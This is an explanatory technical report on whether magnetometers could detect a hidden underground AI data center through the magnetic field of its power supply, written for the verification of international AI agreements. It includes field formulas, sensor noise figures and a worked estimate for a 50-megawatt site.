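# Detecting hidden compute sites by the magnetic fields of their power supply

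## How a large power supply makes a magnetic field

Every conductor carrying an electric current has a magnetic field around it, which alternates if the current does. A large data center runs on alternating current at the power frequency, which is 50 hertz in most of the world and 60 hertz in North America. Its power feed consists of the cables, switchgear and transformers that bring this current from the grid or a power station. If a state hid a cluster of AI chips underground, the feed would still have to carry perhaps tens of megawatts, and soil and rock would barely weaken the field around it. Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether an outside party could find a hidden data center with a magnetometer, an instrument that measures magnetic fields, or from how far away. Any estimate therefore has to rely on physics and on work on related targets, including buried cables,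 mines, military bunkers and uranium enrichment plants.

Interest in such methods comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit the training of advanced AI. Most of these proposals depend on each party being able to check on the others, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) lists detecting undeclared "dark compute" as a critical challenge. On land, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies on inspections backed by satellite and aerial images, and warns that spreading training over many small clusters makes verification harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judge that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time, draws too little power for its electricity use to be a useful clue. It draws about 6 megawatts, roughly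 as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters could together do the work of one site with 100,000 chips. The same doubt applies to magnetic detection because the field of a power feed is proportional to its current. At equal voltage and with the same cable layout, a 6-megawatt site has a tenth of the field of a 60-megawatt one.

### From the substation to the server

A large site gets its electricity from a grid substation at high voltage. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, explains in *Exposure to Magnetic Fields* that power scales with voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and loses less of it as heat. A cable at, say, 132 kilovolts carries the power to the site, where transformers step the voltage down, typically in two stages, to a few hundred volts. Rectifiers then turn the alternating current into the direct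 current that chips use.

Up to the rectifiers, the supply is a three-phase circuit: three conductors carrying equal currents, each a third of a cycle behind the last. The current in each conductor is

I = P / (√3 × V × power factor)

where P is the power, V the voltage between any two of the conductors, and the power factor the fraction of the product of voltage and current that delivers real power (close to 1 for a well-designed installation). The root of three has a simple origin. Measured against the neutral point of the circuit, each conductor is at V/√3, and three conductors each delivering I × V/√3 add up to √3 × V × I. With a power factor of 1, every megawatt needs about 4.4 amperes at 132 kilovolts, 52 amperes at 11 kilovolts and 1,440 amperes at 400 volts.

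The heaviest currents therefore flow inside the site, over short runs, and the lightest flow in the long cable outside. This may favour looking for the site itself, although its transformers are weaker sources than their size suggests. In *Mitigation of Power-Frequency Magnetic Fields*, a doctoral thesis on the substations that supply buildings, Salinas (2001) found that most of a substation's field comes from cables and busbars (the thick metal bars that link pieces of switchgear) rather than from the transformers. According to the Energy Networks Association's *Electric and Magnetic Fields (EMFs) The Facts* (2025), a guide from the British and Irish network companies, large transmission substations also generally produce less than a microtesla themselves, and the field near them comes mainly from the lines and cables that enter.

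Beyond the rectifiers, the current no longer alternates, so its magnetic field is static. A static field of a few nanotesla is very hard to distinguish from the Earth's, which is about 50,000 nanotesla and varies from place to place with the geology. Upstream, the rectifiers draw some current at whole multiples of the power frequency. These harmonics are more useful for working out what a site is than for finding it.

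### Three laws of decline

At distances much shorter than its wavelength, a power-frequency field stays bound to the currents that make it rather than travelling outwards like a radio signal. Salinas points out that this wavelength is 6,000 kilometres at 50 hertz. How fast the field weakens with distance depends on how the currents are arranged.

The slowest decline belongs to a single long wire:

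B = μ₀I / (2πr)

Here B is the field, r the distance and μ₀ a constant of nature. In practical units, B in nanotesla is 200 times the current in amperes divided by the distance in metres, so one ampere gives 2 nanotesla at 100 metres. The field runs in circles around the wire, and its strength times the circumference is the same for every circle, so doubling the distance halves the field. Salinas derives this law as the limit of a formula for a wire of finite length. In the full formula, the field at a distance of half the wire's length is still 71 percent of the value for an infinitely long wire, and well beyond that it falls with the square of distance. A feed several kilometres long therefore acts as a long wire for a sensor a few hundred metres away, but 20 metres of busbar does not.

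In a power cable, only the net current follows this law: the part that fails to cancel among the circuit's conductors and returns through the earth, cable sheaths or other metal. The rest cancels almost completely. Three equal currents spaced a third of a cycle apart add up to zero at every instant. When one conductor carries its full current towards the site, the other two each carry half of it back. A distant sensor is exposed to opposing fields of nearly the same strength, and what remains is due only to the small differences in distance to the three conductors. For a pair of wires carrying current out and back, Salinas finds a field proportional to the gap between them and to the inverse square of distance. The same reasoning for three conductors side by side, with spacing s, gives

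B ≈ √3 × μ₀Is / (2πr²)

The formula agrees well with industry calculations. *Distribution cables*, on the British electricity industry's information site EMFs.info, lists the field of a hypothetical worst-case cable with 1,000 amperes in conductors a metre apart as 0.9 microtesla at 20 metres and 0.1 at 50. The formula gives 0.87 and 0.14.

A compact source such as a transformer, or a loop of busbar in a hall, is a magnetic dipole, and its field falls with the cube of distance:

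B ≈ μ₀m / (4πr³)

where m, the dipole moment, is the current multiplied by the area it encircles and by the number of turns. (Along the axis of the loop the field is twice as large.) The current on one side of the loop runs opposite to the current on the other side, so the fields nearly cancel, as with the pair of wires, but this source is short as well. That accounts for the extra power of distance. A long balanced cable amounts to a row of small loops laid end to end, and the farther away a sensor is, the longer the stretch of the row that contributes to its reading. A transformer has no such row.

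The differences become large within a kilometre. Take a circuit carrying 100 amperes in conductors 0.3 metres apart, suppose that 2 percent of its current is net current, and compare it with a loop of one square metre carrying the same 100 amperes. In empty space the formulas give these fields:

| Source | 10 m | 100 m | 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net current, 2 A | 40 nT | 4 nT | 0.4 nT |
| Balanced current, 100 A | 104 nT | 1 nT | 0.01 nT |
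| Loop of 1 m², 100 A | 10 nT | 0.01 nT | 0.00001 nT |

Close to the cable, the load current produces the stronger field. The net current's field overtakes it at about 26 metres and is about forty times stronger at a kilometre. The small loop stands in for a machine hall, where many larger loops would carry much heavier currents and their fields would partly cancel. The strength of the resulting dipole is not known. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a study by the JASON group of scientific advisers for the Pentagon's research agency, called the strength and shape of such fields the central unknowns. Even so, a hall would need a dipole moment about 40,000 times that of the small loop to match the field of the net current in the table at a kilometre.

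So the case for searching along the feed depends heavily on the net current, which is also its least predictable part. On transmission lines the unbalance is typically a few percent of the load, according to EMFs.info's *Balance within circuit*. Within about 100 metres of a real line, fields calculated from the load currents alone matched the measurements well. To match them over the whole range of distances, the calculation also had to include the unbalance, the earth wire and the currents in the ground. Distribution cables can be even more erratic. The three cores of an 11-kilovolt cable are usually twisted together inside one sheath, so their own field almost vanishes. The remaining field comes from net current in the sheath, which EMFs.info describes as very variable and impossible to predict accurately. Its example cable produces 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06 microtesla at 5, 10 and 20 metres.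 The field halves with each doubling of distance, as the single-wire law requires, and corresponds to a net current of about 5.5 amperes.

The ground also limits how far the 1/r law holds. Net current has to return, and if it returns through the earth, it spreads out and acts like a second, opposite wire deep underground. EMFs.info's *Power law* puts that depth at about 720 metres in ground with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres (a measure of how strongly a material resists current) and 230 metres in ground of 10 ohm-metres. At distances much greater than this depth, the combined field of the two currents again falls with the square of distance. For the 2 amperes in the table, this simple model lowers the field at a kilometre from 0.4 nanotesla to about 0.23 in the more resistive ground and 0.09 in the more conductive ground. A return path nearer the cable, in its own sheath or a parallel pipe,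 would reduce the field much more.

A state could use these effects to weaken the field from a hidden site's power supply. It could lay the three conductors in a tight triangle, which reduces the field at 20 metres from 0.10 to 0.02 microtesla for EMFs.info's typical 132-kilovolt cables. It could also balance the load among the phases and choose transformer connections that block net current. Engineers already take these steps for ordinary reasons, so even a feed that wasn't designed for concealment may produce a fairly weak field.

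### Why burial does not hide the field

Burying a cable hides it from view and blocks its electric field. A cable's voltage produces the electric field, and its current produces the magnetic field. Even poor conductors such as trees, buildings and skin weaken an electric field, while magnetic fields pass through most materials, according to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS, 2002). The metal sheath of a high-voltage cable blocks its electric field completely. In *Experimental Demonstration of Underground Structure Characterization Using Sensitive Magnetic Sensors*, a report for the US Air Force, Ganguly (1999) judged it impractical to measure electric fields at a distance, partly because the natural field is mostly vertical and swamps the horizontal component whenever the sensor tilts slightly.

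The magnetic field can be stronger above a buried cable than under an overhead line, because a person on the surface is closer to the conductors. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *High voltage lines and health* (2007), this happens only in a narrow strip directly above a shallow cable, and beyond about 10 metres to the side the buried cable has the lower field. The soil has almost no effect on this faster decline. Insulated cables can lie closer together than bare overhead wires, so their fields cancel better, as EMFs.info's *Electricity systems and sources* notes. However, the cables need enough space between them to cool. According to EMF-Portal's *Underground cables*, cables up to 110 kilovolts lie in compact bundles about a metre deep, but higher-voltage cables need wider spacing and lie 2 to 3 metres down. A concealer who raises the voltage to reduce the current may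 therefore lose part of the benefit to wider spacing.

What little the ground does absorb depends on the skin depth, the distance over which a conducting medium weakens an alternating field to about 37 percent. The changing field drives currents in the ground, and their own field opposes it. Happer and colleagues give the skin depth in metres as

δ ≈ 500 √(resistivity / frequency)

with resistivity in ohm-metres and frequency in hertz. Ground of 100 ohm-metres has a skin depth of about 700 metres at 50 hertz. The same study mentions granodiorite in Alaska at about 1,000 ohm-metres and chalk in Texas at 30, above shale at less than 10; these correspond to roughly 2,200, 390 and at most 220 metres. By this measure, 3 metres of 100-ohm-metre soil over a cable takes away less than half a percent of the field, and 100 metres of the same ground over a cavern about 13 percent. In the shale the cavern's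 field would lose more than a third.

Happer and colleagues conclude that between 10 and 1,000 hertz the field outside a facility falls with distance as it would in free space. This is a fair approximation at 50 hertz and a few hundred metres. It becomes doubtful at a kilometre, which exceeds the skin depth in much ordinary ground. It is more doubtful for harmonics, since at 550 hertz, the eleventh harmonic of 50 hertz, the skin depth in 100-ohm-metre ground is only about 210 metres.

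Unlike soil, metal can substantially weaken an alternating magnetic field. A copper or aluminium plate does this through the currents induced in it, and an iron plate by drawing the field into itself. In Salinas's model, the field at a distance of 20 centimetres fell from 2.5 to 0.5 microtesla when an iron plate was added. Conducting plates have to be continuous, because slits and holes interrupt the induced currents. Shielding is much less effective against the field from a net current. An iron pipe around a cable doesn't change the total current inside it, so the field outside stays the same unless a return current flows along the pipe.

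The Energy Networks Association explains that an appliance has an electric field whenever it is plugged in, but a magnetic field only when it draws current. The feed to an idle site would therefore produce almost no magnetic field. A working site's field rises and falls with its load, so a sensor left in place could record when the machines run.

### What a sensor can resolve

Sensor noise determines the smallest field that a magnetometer can resolve. It is measured in picotesla per square root of hertz (a picotesla is a thousandth of a nanotesla) because random noise falls with the square root of the averaging time. Averaging for 100 seconds instead of one lowers the noise tenfold, so a sensor with noise of 10 picotesla per root hertz can then resolve about 1 picotesla at a single known frequency.

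The simplest sensor for an alternating field is an induction coil, many turns of wire in which a changing field induces a voltage. Ganguly reported noise of about 0.1 picotesla per root hertz at 1 hertz for coils his company had built. They were bulky, mainly because they had to work at frequencies far below 1 hertz. A coil meant only for the power frequency can be smaller. The induced voltage also grows with frequency, which makes a 50-hertz field easier to detect.

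Fluxgate magnetometers are more compact. A strong alternating current drives a magnetic core back and forth into saturation. Any outside field makes this cycle lopsided, and a second coil can measure by how much. *Precision Magnetometers for Aerospace Applications* (Bennett, Vyhnalek and colleagues, 2021) puts fluxgate noise at around 10 picotesla per root hertz. Ganguly's best fluxgates were at 5 picotesla per root hertz over two decades earlier, so the technology is mature.

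Optically pumped magnetometers use a laser to align the spins of atoms in a small glass cell of vapour. The spins precess in a magnetic field and alter the light that passes through the cell. The best laboratory instrument in the review by Bennett and colleagues had noise of 0.00016 picotesla per root hertz. Such records are a poor guide to fieldwork, because the most sensitive type does not work in a field of even a few microtesla unless heavy shielding or extra coils cancel it, and the Earth's field is 50 microtesla. The most sensitive commercial instrument, also atomic, reached 0.3 picotesla at 1 hertz, and a miniature version weighing less than half a kilogram reached 15 picotesla.

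SQUIDs (superconducting quantum interference devices) detect the magnetic flux through a superconducting loop. They reach sensitivities below 0.001 picotesla per root hertz and can operate in the Earth's field, but they need cryogenic cooling. Diamond magnetometers use a defect in the crystal where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. The defect glows red under green light, and the glow dims when microwaves are applied at frequencies that shift with the magnetic field. These magnetometers can resolve detail down to the atomic scale, which is a great advantage in a microscope but doesn't help measure the field of a cable hundreds of metres away.

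These figures date from 1999 and 2021, and several apply at 1 hertz, where fluxgates have extra low-frequency noise, so they are more likely to understate than overstate the instruments' performance at the power frequency. After 100 seconds, an ordinary fluxgate could resolve 1 picotesla, well below the example cable's fields in the table above. At a kilometre, the cable's balanced current produces 10 picotesla and its net current about 90 to 230. The small loop's field, at 0.01 picotesla, would be at the limit of Ganguly's coil. These comparisons assume that the sensor stays still. Tilting it by a millionth of a radian in the Earth's field can change its reading by 50 picotesla, which is a serious problem for sensors on aircraft.

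Natural magnetic noise comes from lightning, mostly near the equator, and from disturbances of the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere), mostly near the poles. It travels around the world between the ground and the ionosphere. Happer and colleagues thought this noise limited detection more than the instruments did. It weakens as frequency rises through the low range, so 50 hertz is a better frequency for detection than 1 hertz. Happer's group also saw ways to reduce the noise. The natural field in this range should be mostly horizontal, so a sensor that measures only the vertical component may avoid much of it. The field of electrical machinery also tends to rotate, whereas natural noise perhaps does not, which might help separate the two. Salinas's analysis gives this second idea some support for cables, since the field of three-phase conductors generally traces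 an ellipse. A more established method uses a second sensor some distance away. Ganguly notes that natural fluctuations below about 10 hertz are similar over large distances, so subtracting one reading from the other removes much of the shared noise.

Clutter, meaning fields at the same frequency from other lines, substations and machines, is harder to deal with. In any settled area it is far stronger than the target's field. The Energy Networks Association puts the average field in the great majority of British homes between 10 and 200 nanotesla, and the field 50 metres to the side of the largest pylon lines at 400 to 600. The net current of the example cable produces at most a quarter of a nanotesla a kilometre away. Averaging suppresses random fluctuations, but everything on one grid alternates in step, so averaging cannot separate the field of the hidden feed from that of a farmhouse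 or a distant pylon line. A site with its own generator, cut off from the grid, would be an exception, because its frequency would drift slightly against that of the surrounding network and a long recording could separate the two. For a site on the grid, a searcher has to rely on where the field is strong, how it changes with distance, and how it varies over time.

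## A worked estimate for a 50-megawatt underground site

This estimate is for an imaginary underground data center that draws 50 megawatts from the grid through a buried power feed. Its numbers are the author's own calculation. A site of this size would matter to a treaty on AI. The research group Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, a catalogue of AI data centers seen from space, lists one at Øvrebø in Norway whose computers use 42 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that these computers match 51,000 H100 chips and cost $1.6 billion. If cooling and electrical losses add about a fifth, that site draws roughly 50 megawatts.

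### Voltage and current

At a power factor of 1, a 50-megawatt site draws 875 amperes in each phase at 33 kilovolts and 219 at 132 kilovolts. The feed's magnetic field is therefore a quarter as strong at the higher voltage.

The supply to Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine at Måløy on the Norwegian coast, is evidence for the higher voltage. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*, a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network raised the site's available power from 20 to 80 megawatts. The extra 60 megawatts require 262 amperes per phase. The operator put the new transformers, in 30-megawatt modules, in separate halls deep inside the mountain. Its marketing chief, Mats Andersson, says in Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* that the main aim was to keep people and drones away from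 them. A state with a secret site would have the same reason to do this, and its feed would then run at 132 kilovolts all the way into the rock. Beyond the transformers, Lefdal distributes power at 22 kilovolts. A 50-megawatt site would need 1,312 amperes at that voltage, but the cables carrying it would be inside the mountain.

The example still uses 33 kilovolts because a builder might prefer to draw on a local distribution network rather than ask for a conspicuous new high-voltage connection, and because the lower voltage makes the feed easier to detect. At 132 kilovolts, the feed's fields would be a quarter as strong.

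### What the balanced current produces

Suppose that the three cables of the feed lie in a triangle, with 0.1 metres between the centres of any two. Real cables come close to this. del-Pino-López, Cruz-Romero and Bravo-Rodríguez (2024), in *Evaluation of the power frequency magnetic field generated by three-core armored cables*, studied a 132-kilovolt cable whose three cores are each 92 millimetres across and lie against one another inside a single jacket. For a triangle with spacing s, the field at a distance r much larger than s is

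B ≈ √(3/2) × μ₀Is / (2πr²) = 2.45 × 10⁻⁷ × I × s / r²

with B in tesla, I in amperes and both lengths in metres. This is the formula for three conductors side by side, except that √(3/2) replaces √3, so the triangle produces 71 percent of the row's field at the same spacing. The two layouts also differ in how the field moves. Far from a row of conductors, the field swings back and forth along a fixed line. Far from a triangle, it keeps the same strength and turns through a full circle fifty times a second.

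With 875 amperes, the formula gives 214 nanotesla at 10 metres, 2.1 nanotesla at 100 metres and 21 picotesla at a kilometre.

These values are idealised, because one set of cables would rarely carry the whole current. The cable that del-Pino-López and colleagues studied is rated for 732 amperes, so an engineer delivering 875 amperes would normally split the current among two or more parallel sets. If every set is balanced and has the same orientation, the fields add up to the same total as for a single set. If the orientations differ, the fields partly cancel. Uneven sharing strengthens the field by creating a current loop as wide as the gap between the sets, but the effect is small. If one set carries 11 amperes too many and another half a metre away carries 11 too few, the field grows by at most 5 percent.

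A more serious error arises if the feed is a three-core cable, because the formula assumes straight, parallel conductors and the cores of such a cable twist around one another. Del-Pino-López and colleagues calculated a weaker field for twisted cores than for parallel ones, and the difference grew with distance. For this type of feed, 21 picotesla at a kilometre is therefore much too high, and almost all of the distant field must come from net current.

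### One percent out of balance

Suppose 1 percent of the current, 8.75 amperes, is net current. Under the single-wire law, this produces a field of 175 nanotesla at 10 metres, 17 at 100 metres and 1.7 at a kilometre. This field is a little weaker than that of the balanced current at 10 metres, but about 80 times as strong at a kilometre.

Such a small imbalance matters this much because the fields of the balanced currents cancel almost completely. At a kilometre, the sensor's distances to the three cables differ by at most 0.1 metres, or one part in 10,000, so only about one part in 8,000 of a single conductor's field remains. The field from an imbalance of one part in 100 does not cancel. It equals the remaining field of the balanced currents at a distance of 1.22 times the cable spacing divided by the unbalanced fraction, which is 12 metres for this imbalance and 122 metres for an imbalance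 of only 0.1 percent.

One percent is plausible but not well supported. EMFs.info gives a few percent for transmission lines, which would make one percent look low. *Evaluation of Field Reduction Technologies* (1997), an IIT Research Institute report for the American government, lists unbalanced current as often the largest source of the field around distribution lines. But those lines serve many small customers, each connected to one phase or another, while a data center is a single customer that takes power from all three, so its supply may be better balanced. In the laboratory tests that del-Pino-López and colleagues used, a cable carrying 745 amperes had a net current of less than 3 amperes in its armour, or 0.4 percent. A test rig has no long run of earth beside it, so this result is also a weak guide to a buried feed several kilometres long.

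The resulting 175 nanotesla at 10 metres is at least of a familiar size, beside the 110 that EMF-Portal lists for British distribution cables.

### Where the net current returns

The single-wire law omits the net current's return path, which begins to matter once the sensor is about as far from the cable as that path is.

For a current that returns through the earth, the engineer John Carson worked out the effect in *Wave Propagation in Overhead Wires with Ground Return* (1926). Real ground has hills, layers and wet patches that rule out a complete solution, so he replaced it with a flat and uniform earth. His answer takes the form of an infinite series. Vismor's *Carson's Equations*, a technical note, gives the first terms, which engineers commonly use on their own at 60 hertz. With only these terms, the height of the wire above the ground cancels out of the formula for its inductance. What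 remains is the inductance of a wire whose current comes back along a second wire at a depth in metres of

D ≈ 659 √(resistivity / frequency)

with resistivity in ohm-metres and frequency in hertz. Engineers call this Carson's earth-return depth.

Vismor's note gives typical resistivities of 10 ohm-metres for swampy ground, 100 for average damp earth and 1,000 for dry earth. At 50 hertz, the corresponding return depths are about 290 metres, 930 metres and 2.9 kilometres. Dry sand and gravel can reach 10,000 ohm-metres, according to a tutorial by Field Precision, a maker of field-modelling software, and the depth would then exceed 9 kilometres. EMFs.info uses depths of 230 and 720 metres, which are about a quarter smaller because they are close to the skin depth. Using these depths instead of the return depths changes the field at a kilometre by about 15 percent, which is small compared with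 the uncertainty about the net current.

For a sensor on the surface, the combined field of the feed's net current and its return at depth D is

B = μ₀I D / (2πr √(r² + D²))

The field approaches the single-wire law close to the cable and the inverse-square law far away. In average damp earth, the return current reduces the field by less than 1 percent at 100 metres. It reduces the field from 1.7 to 1.2 nanotesla at a kilometre, and from 175 to 16 picotesla at 10 kilometres.

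A Swiss railway provides a real case at this scale. Electric trains draw current from an overhead wire, and the current returns through the rails and the ground, without the cancellation that occurs in a three-phase circuit. *Characterisation of the Bedretto Underground Site for Fundamental Physics Experiments* (Penning, Angelides and colleagues, 2025) reports magnetic field measurements taken 3.5 kilometres into a 5.2-kilometre tunnel, under more than 1,400 metres of rock. The far end of the tunnel meets the Furka railway, so the fluxgate was about 1.7 kilometres from the track. A peak at 16.7 hertz, the frequency of the railway's supply, stood well above the rest of the spectrum. Metal services in the tunnel may have brought some of the return current closer to the sensor, so the recording can't be used to check the formula. It does confirm that an ordinary fluxgate deep underground can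 detect a strong unbalanced supply from more than a kilometre away.

### The transformer and the hall

The third source is a transformer, with an assumed field of 1 microtesla at 10 metres. Treated as a magnetic dipole, it produces 1 nanotesla at 100 metres and 1 picotesla at a kilometre. The assumed field is high for a transformer alone, because National Grid's *Is living next to a substation safe?* gives 1 or 2 microtesla as typical at the boundary of a substation, and most of that field usually comes from the lines and cables entering it.

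The assumption is less generous if the dipole also has to represent the low-voltage busbars. A field of 1 microtesla at 10 metres corresponds to a dipole moment of 10,000 ampere-square-metres. One set of busbars delivering 2 megawatts at 400 volts carries 2,887 amperes per phase, and it has this same moment if the bars are 10 metres long and lie side by side, 0.2 metres apart. A 50-megawatt site would need 25 such sets. If they all pointed the same way and their currents were in phase, they would produce 25 picotesla at a kilometre, slightly more than the balanced feed. With random orientations, the total would be closer to 5 picotesla. The layout of the hall could therefore change the result more than the transformers do.

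Rock makes the hall harder to detect mainly by keeping the sensor far away. Above a hall 300 metres down, the assumed transformer's field is at most 37 picotesla, even before absorption by the rock. Absorption has a smaller effect. For KAGRA, a gravitational-wave observatory in a Japanese mine, *Construction of KAGRA* (2017) gives calculated values for the natural field of 0.9 of its surface strength at 10 hertz and 0.7 at 100 hertz. The same law implies about 0.78 at 50 hertz. But the feed may lie only a metre or two below the surface until it enters the mountain, so a searcher on foot could pass almost directly over it.

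### The three sources against sensor noise

The table compares the three sources with the typical fluxgate noise given by Bennett and colleagues, which comes to about 10 picotesla after one second and 1 picotesla after 100 seconds. The last two columns show the distances at which each field falls to those levels. The author calculated all values for a 33-kilovolt feed and damp earth of 100 ohm-metres.

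| Source | 10 m | 100 m | 1 km | 10 km | Equals noise after 1 s | Equals noise after 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced current, 875 A | 214 nT | 2.1 nT | 21 pT | 0.2 pT | 1.5 km | 4.6 km |
| Net current, 8.75 A, earth return | 175 nT | 17 nT | 1.2 nT | 16 pT | 13 km | 40 km |
| Transformer | 1,000 nT | 1 nT | 1 pT | 0.001 pT | 0.5 km | 1 km |

The longest distances are unrealistic because they assume a straight feed much longer than the distance to the sensor. From 10 kilometres away, a 5-kilometre feed acts as a short source, and its net current produces about 4 picotesla instead of 16. Detection also requires a field stronger than the noise. For a signal five times the noise after 100 seconds, the balanced current's range drops from 4.6 to 2.1 kilometres and the transformer's from 1 kilometre to about 600 metres.

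The assumed noise is close to what field instruments achieve. At Bedretto, Penning and colleagues recorded a noise floor of about 15 picotesla per root hertz above 1 hertz, partly from the electronics that digitised the signal. *First report of long term measurements of the MGGL laboratory* (2016) describes a Hungarian underground laboratory whose induction coils have much lower noise, below 0.1 picotesla per root hertz between 1 and 100 hertz. With such coils, a few seconds of recording would be enough for the balanced feed to stand above the noise at 10 kilometres, if nothing else produced a field at 50 hertz.

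Some of the background magnetic field is natural. Lightning excites resonances between the ground and the ionosphere, and seven of them were visible at the KAGRA mine, from 7.8 hertz up to about 50 hertz. The IIT report gives a natural alternating field of about 20 picotesla at 60 hertz, almost the same as the field from the balanced feed at a kilometre. Averaging reduces the natural field because it is not synchronized with the grid.

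The sensor's own movement can also create a signal. Guinchard, Buchmueller and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Measurements in the Sedrun Access Shaft to the Gotthard Base Tunnel*, placed fluxgates at the top and bottom of an 800-metre shaft in the Swiss Alps. When the ventilation ran, the upper sensor recorded considerable activity below 10 hertz. The lower sensor, sheltered from the wind, recorded nothing similar, so they concluded that the airflow had shaken the upper one in the Earth's steady field. A search at 50 hertz would avoid most of this disturbance, though a sensor fixed to a vibrating machine or vehicle could still be affected.

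### Why other lines set the limit

In most inhabited places, the fields of other power lines mask the feed at much shorter distances than sensor noise does. For an overhead line that carries 500 amperes in three conductors side by side, 5 metres apart, the formula for a row gives 87 nanotesla at 100 metres. At 6.4 kilometres the line's field is still 21 picotesla, the same as that of the balanced buried feed at 1 kilometre. The line carries less current than the feed, but its conductors are fifty times as far apart.

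British data suggest that the assumed line is fairly weak. EMFs.info's *Overall summary* lists average fields of 136, 34 and 15 nanotesla at 100, 200 and 300 metres, calculated from the actual loads of transmission lines. These fields are about 1.6 times those of the assumed line and fall with the square of distance, consistent with the formula. If they continue to fall at that rate, the average line's field drops to 21 picotesla, the same as the feed's, 8 kilometres from the line. Net current extends the reach further. If 3 percent of the assumed line's 500 amperes is unbalanced and returns through average damp earth, these 15 amperes produce 68 picotesla at 6.4 kilometres, about three times as much as the balanced current, and 21 picotesla at 11 kilometres.

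The comparison is less discouraging if the feed also has a net current. At a kilometre, its 8.75 amperes produce 1.2 nanotesla, and the overhead line with 15 amperes of net current would have to be within about 1.4 kilometres to match that. Even then, smaller lines interfere. According to *Sensitive magnetometry in challenging environments* (2020), distribution lines produce 10 to 20 nanotesla at 30 metres. If such a line produces 15 nanotesla at that distance and is perfectly balanced, its field at about 800 metres is as strong as the balanced feed's field at a kilometre. If the 15 nanotesla come from net current, the line's field is still that strong much farther away.

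Neither filtering nor averaging can separate these fields, because both alternate at the frequency of the grid. A better sensor does not help either, because it records both fields more precisely. The MGGL laboratory had excellent coils underground, but interference at 50, 100 and 150 hertz, mostly from the laboratory's own electricity supply, dominated the record throughout and made natural signals unrecognisable. A search party that brought a generator or parked near a building would have the same problem.

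A searcher has to be close enough for the feed's field to exceed the background. With a background of 10 nanotesla, the low end of the range for British homes, the field from the balanced current does so within 46 metres and the field from the net current within about 170. With 100 nanotesla, those distances shrink to 15 and 17 metres. In remote country the background may be a thousand times lower. For instance, the load current of an average British transmission line produces only about 14 picotesla ten kilometres away. There, a search from a kilometre or more away is possible in principle, but the feed has to start somewhere on the grid, and the lines that supply it are likely to be the strongest sources in the area.

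### Separating the feed from its surroundings

At one spot, a three-axis sensor can measure the strength and phase of the 50-hertz field along each axis, which gives six numbers. Even a few cables and lines together have more than six unknown properties, so the searcher has to measure at several places, or for a long time, and look for a pattern that the known lines cannot explain.

The most useful pattern is how the field changes over a short distance. The field of a distant source is nearly uniform. If two sensors stand 100 metres apart on a line leading to the source, their readings of the balanced feed at a kilometre differ by about 4.3 picotesla, while their readings of the overhead line at 6.4 kilometres differ by only 0.7. The two fields are equally strong at either sensor alone, but after one reading is subtracted from the other, the feed's signal is more than six times the line's.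 Subtraction also weakens the signal. After 100 seconds, the combined noise of two fluxgates is about 1.4 picotesla, a third of the feed's 4.3. Subtraction works much better closer to the feed, because the feed's field rises steeply there while the distant line's hardly changes.

The direction of the magnetic field also helps locate a conductor. The field of a single current is at right angles to the shortest line from the sensor to the wire. *Grabbing power line conductors based on the measurements of the magnetic field* (2023) uses this geometry to locate an overhead conductor. Measurements at two places give two bearings, which cross at the conductor. The method assumes that one current dominates. If a second power line contributes to the field, the bearings cross in the wrong place and shift as the loads change.

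Three-phase currents make the magnetic field near a cable rotate, tracing an ellipse. According to the IIT report, this ellipse lies in a plane at right angles to the conductors, so a searcher who finds the plane knows which way the cable runs and can compare this with the lines on a map. Most three-axis meters combine the readings of their coils into one value, which overstates the maximum of an elliptical field, typically by 10 to 15 percent and sometimes by 30. This error hardly matters for detection, but the combined value also leaves out the shape of the ellipse, so the searcher needs the three separate signals and their phases.

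Changes over time can identify a source even when its field is weaker than the background. At Bedretto, the 16.7-hertz peak shrank greatly between ten at night and four in the morning, when no regular trains ran. At Sedrun, Guinchard and colleagues likewise found that the field at the bottom of the shaft varied with traffic in the tunnel below. They also sorted 738 hours of recordings from the top of the shaft by the activity there. In quiet periods, the railway's frequency dominated. When technical services ran, usually at night for about six hours, the 50-hertz supply and other components became more prominent, and each elevator trip caused a separate disturbance.

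Both teams had advantages that a searcher would lack. The railway uses a different frequency from the 50-hertz grid, so the grid did not mask its signal. The teams also knew when the trains ran, and Guinchard and colleagues had the railway's log of every train, whereas nobody outside a hidden data center knows its schedule. A searcher could still compare readings from a sensor near the suspected route with readings from another several kilometres away. The region's daily rise and fall in demand would appear at both, so a change that appeared only near the route would point to a local load. The comparison would not show whether that load was a data center, a factory or a pumping station.

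### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the field at one kilometre when each assumption is varied separately. These figures are also from the author's calculation. The standard case assumes a voltage of 33 kilovolts, a spacing of 0.1 metres, a net current of 1 percent and ground of 100 ohm-metres.

| Case | Balanced current | Net current |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 21 pT | 1,190 pT |
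| 132 kV | 5 pT | 300 pT |
| Spacing of 0.3 m | 64 pT | 1,190 pT |
| Net current of 0.1% | 21 pT | 119 pT |
| Net current of 3% | 21 pT | 3,580 pT |
| Ground of 10 ohm-metres | 21 pT | 490 pT |
| Ground of 1,000 ohm-metres | 21 pT | 1,660 pT |

Voltage changes both fields by a factor of four if the net current stays the same fraction of the load. Spacing affects only the balanced current's field, which is the smaller of the two at this distance unless the net current is almost zero. The net current's field differs by a little more than a factor of three between swampy and dry earth. The imbalance has by far the largest effect. The field grows thirtyfold as the imbalance rises from 0.1 to 3 percent. If there is no net current, only the balanced current's 21 picotesla remain, or far less if the cable is twisted.

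The same uncertainty affects how far away a searcher could detect the feed. Against a background of 10 nanotesla, a 33-kilovolt feed with no net current is detectable within 46 metres, and one with a net current of 3 percent within about 470 metres. At 132 kilovolts, the voltage that Lefdal uses, the distance ranges from 23 to 130 metres. A builder who tried to weaken the field could probably reduce the distance towards the lower end of the range, at some cost. The searcher can look up the usual voltage of such a connection and measure the resistivity of the ground, but can learn the net current only by measuring the field of the feed itself.

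## Locating and measuring buried power cables from the ground

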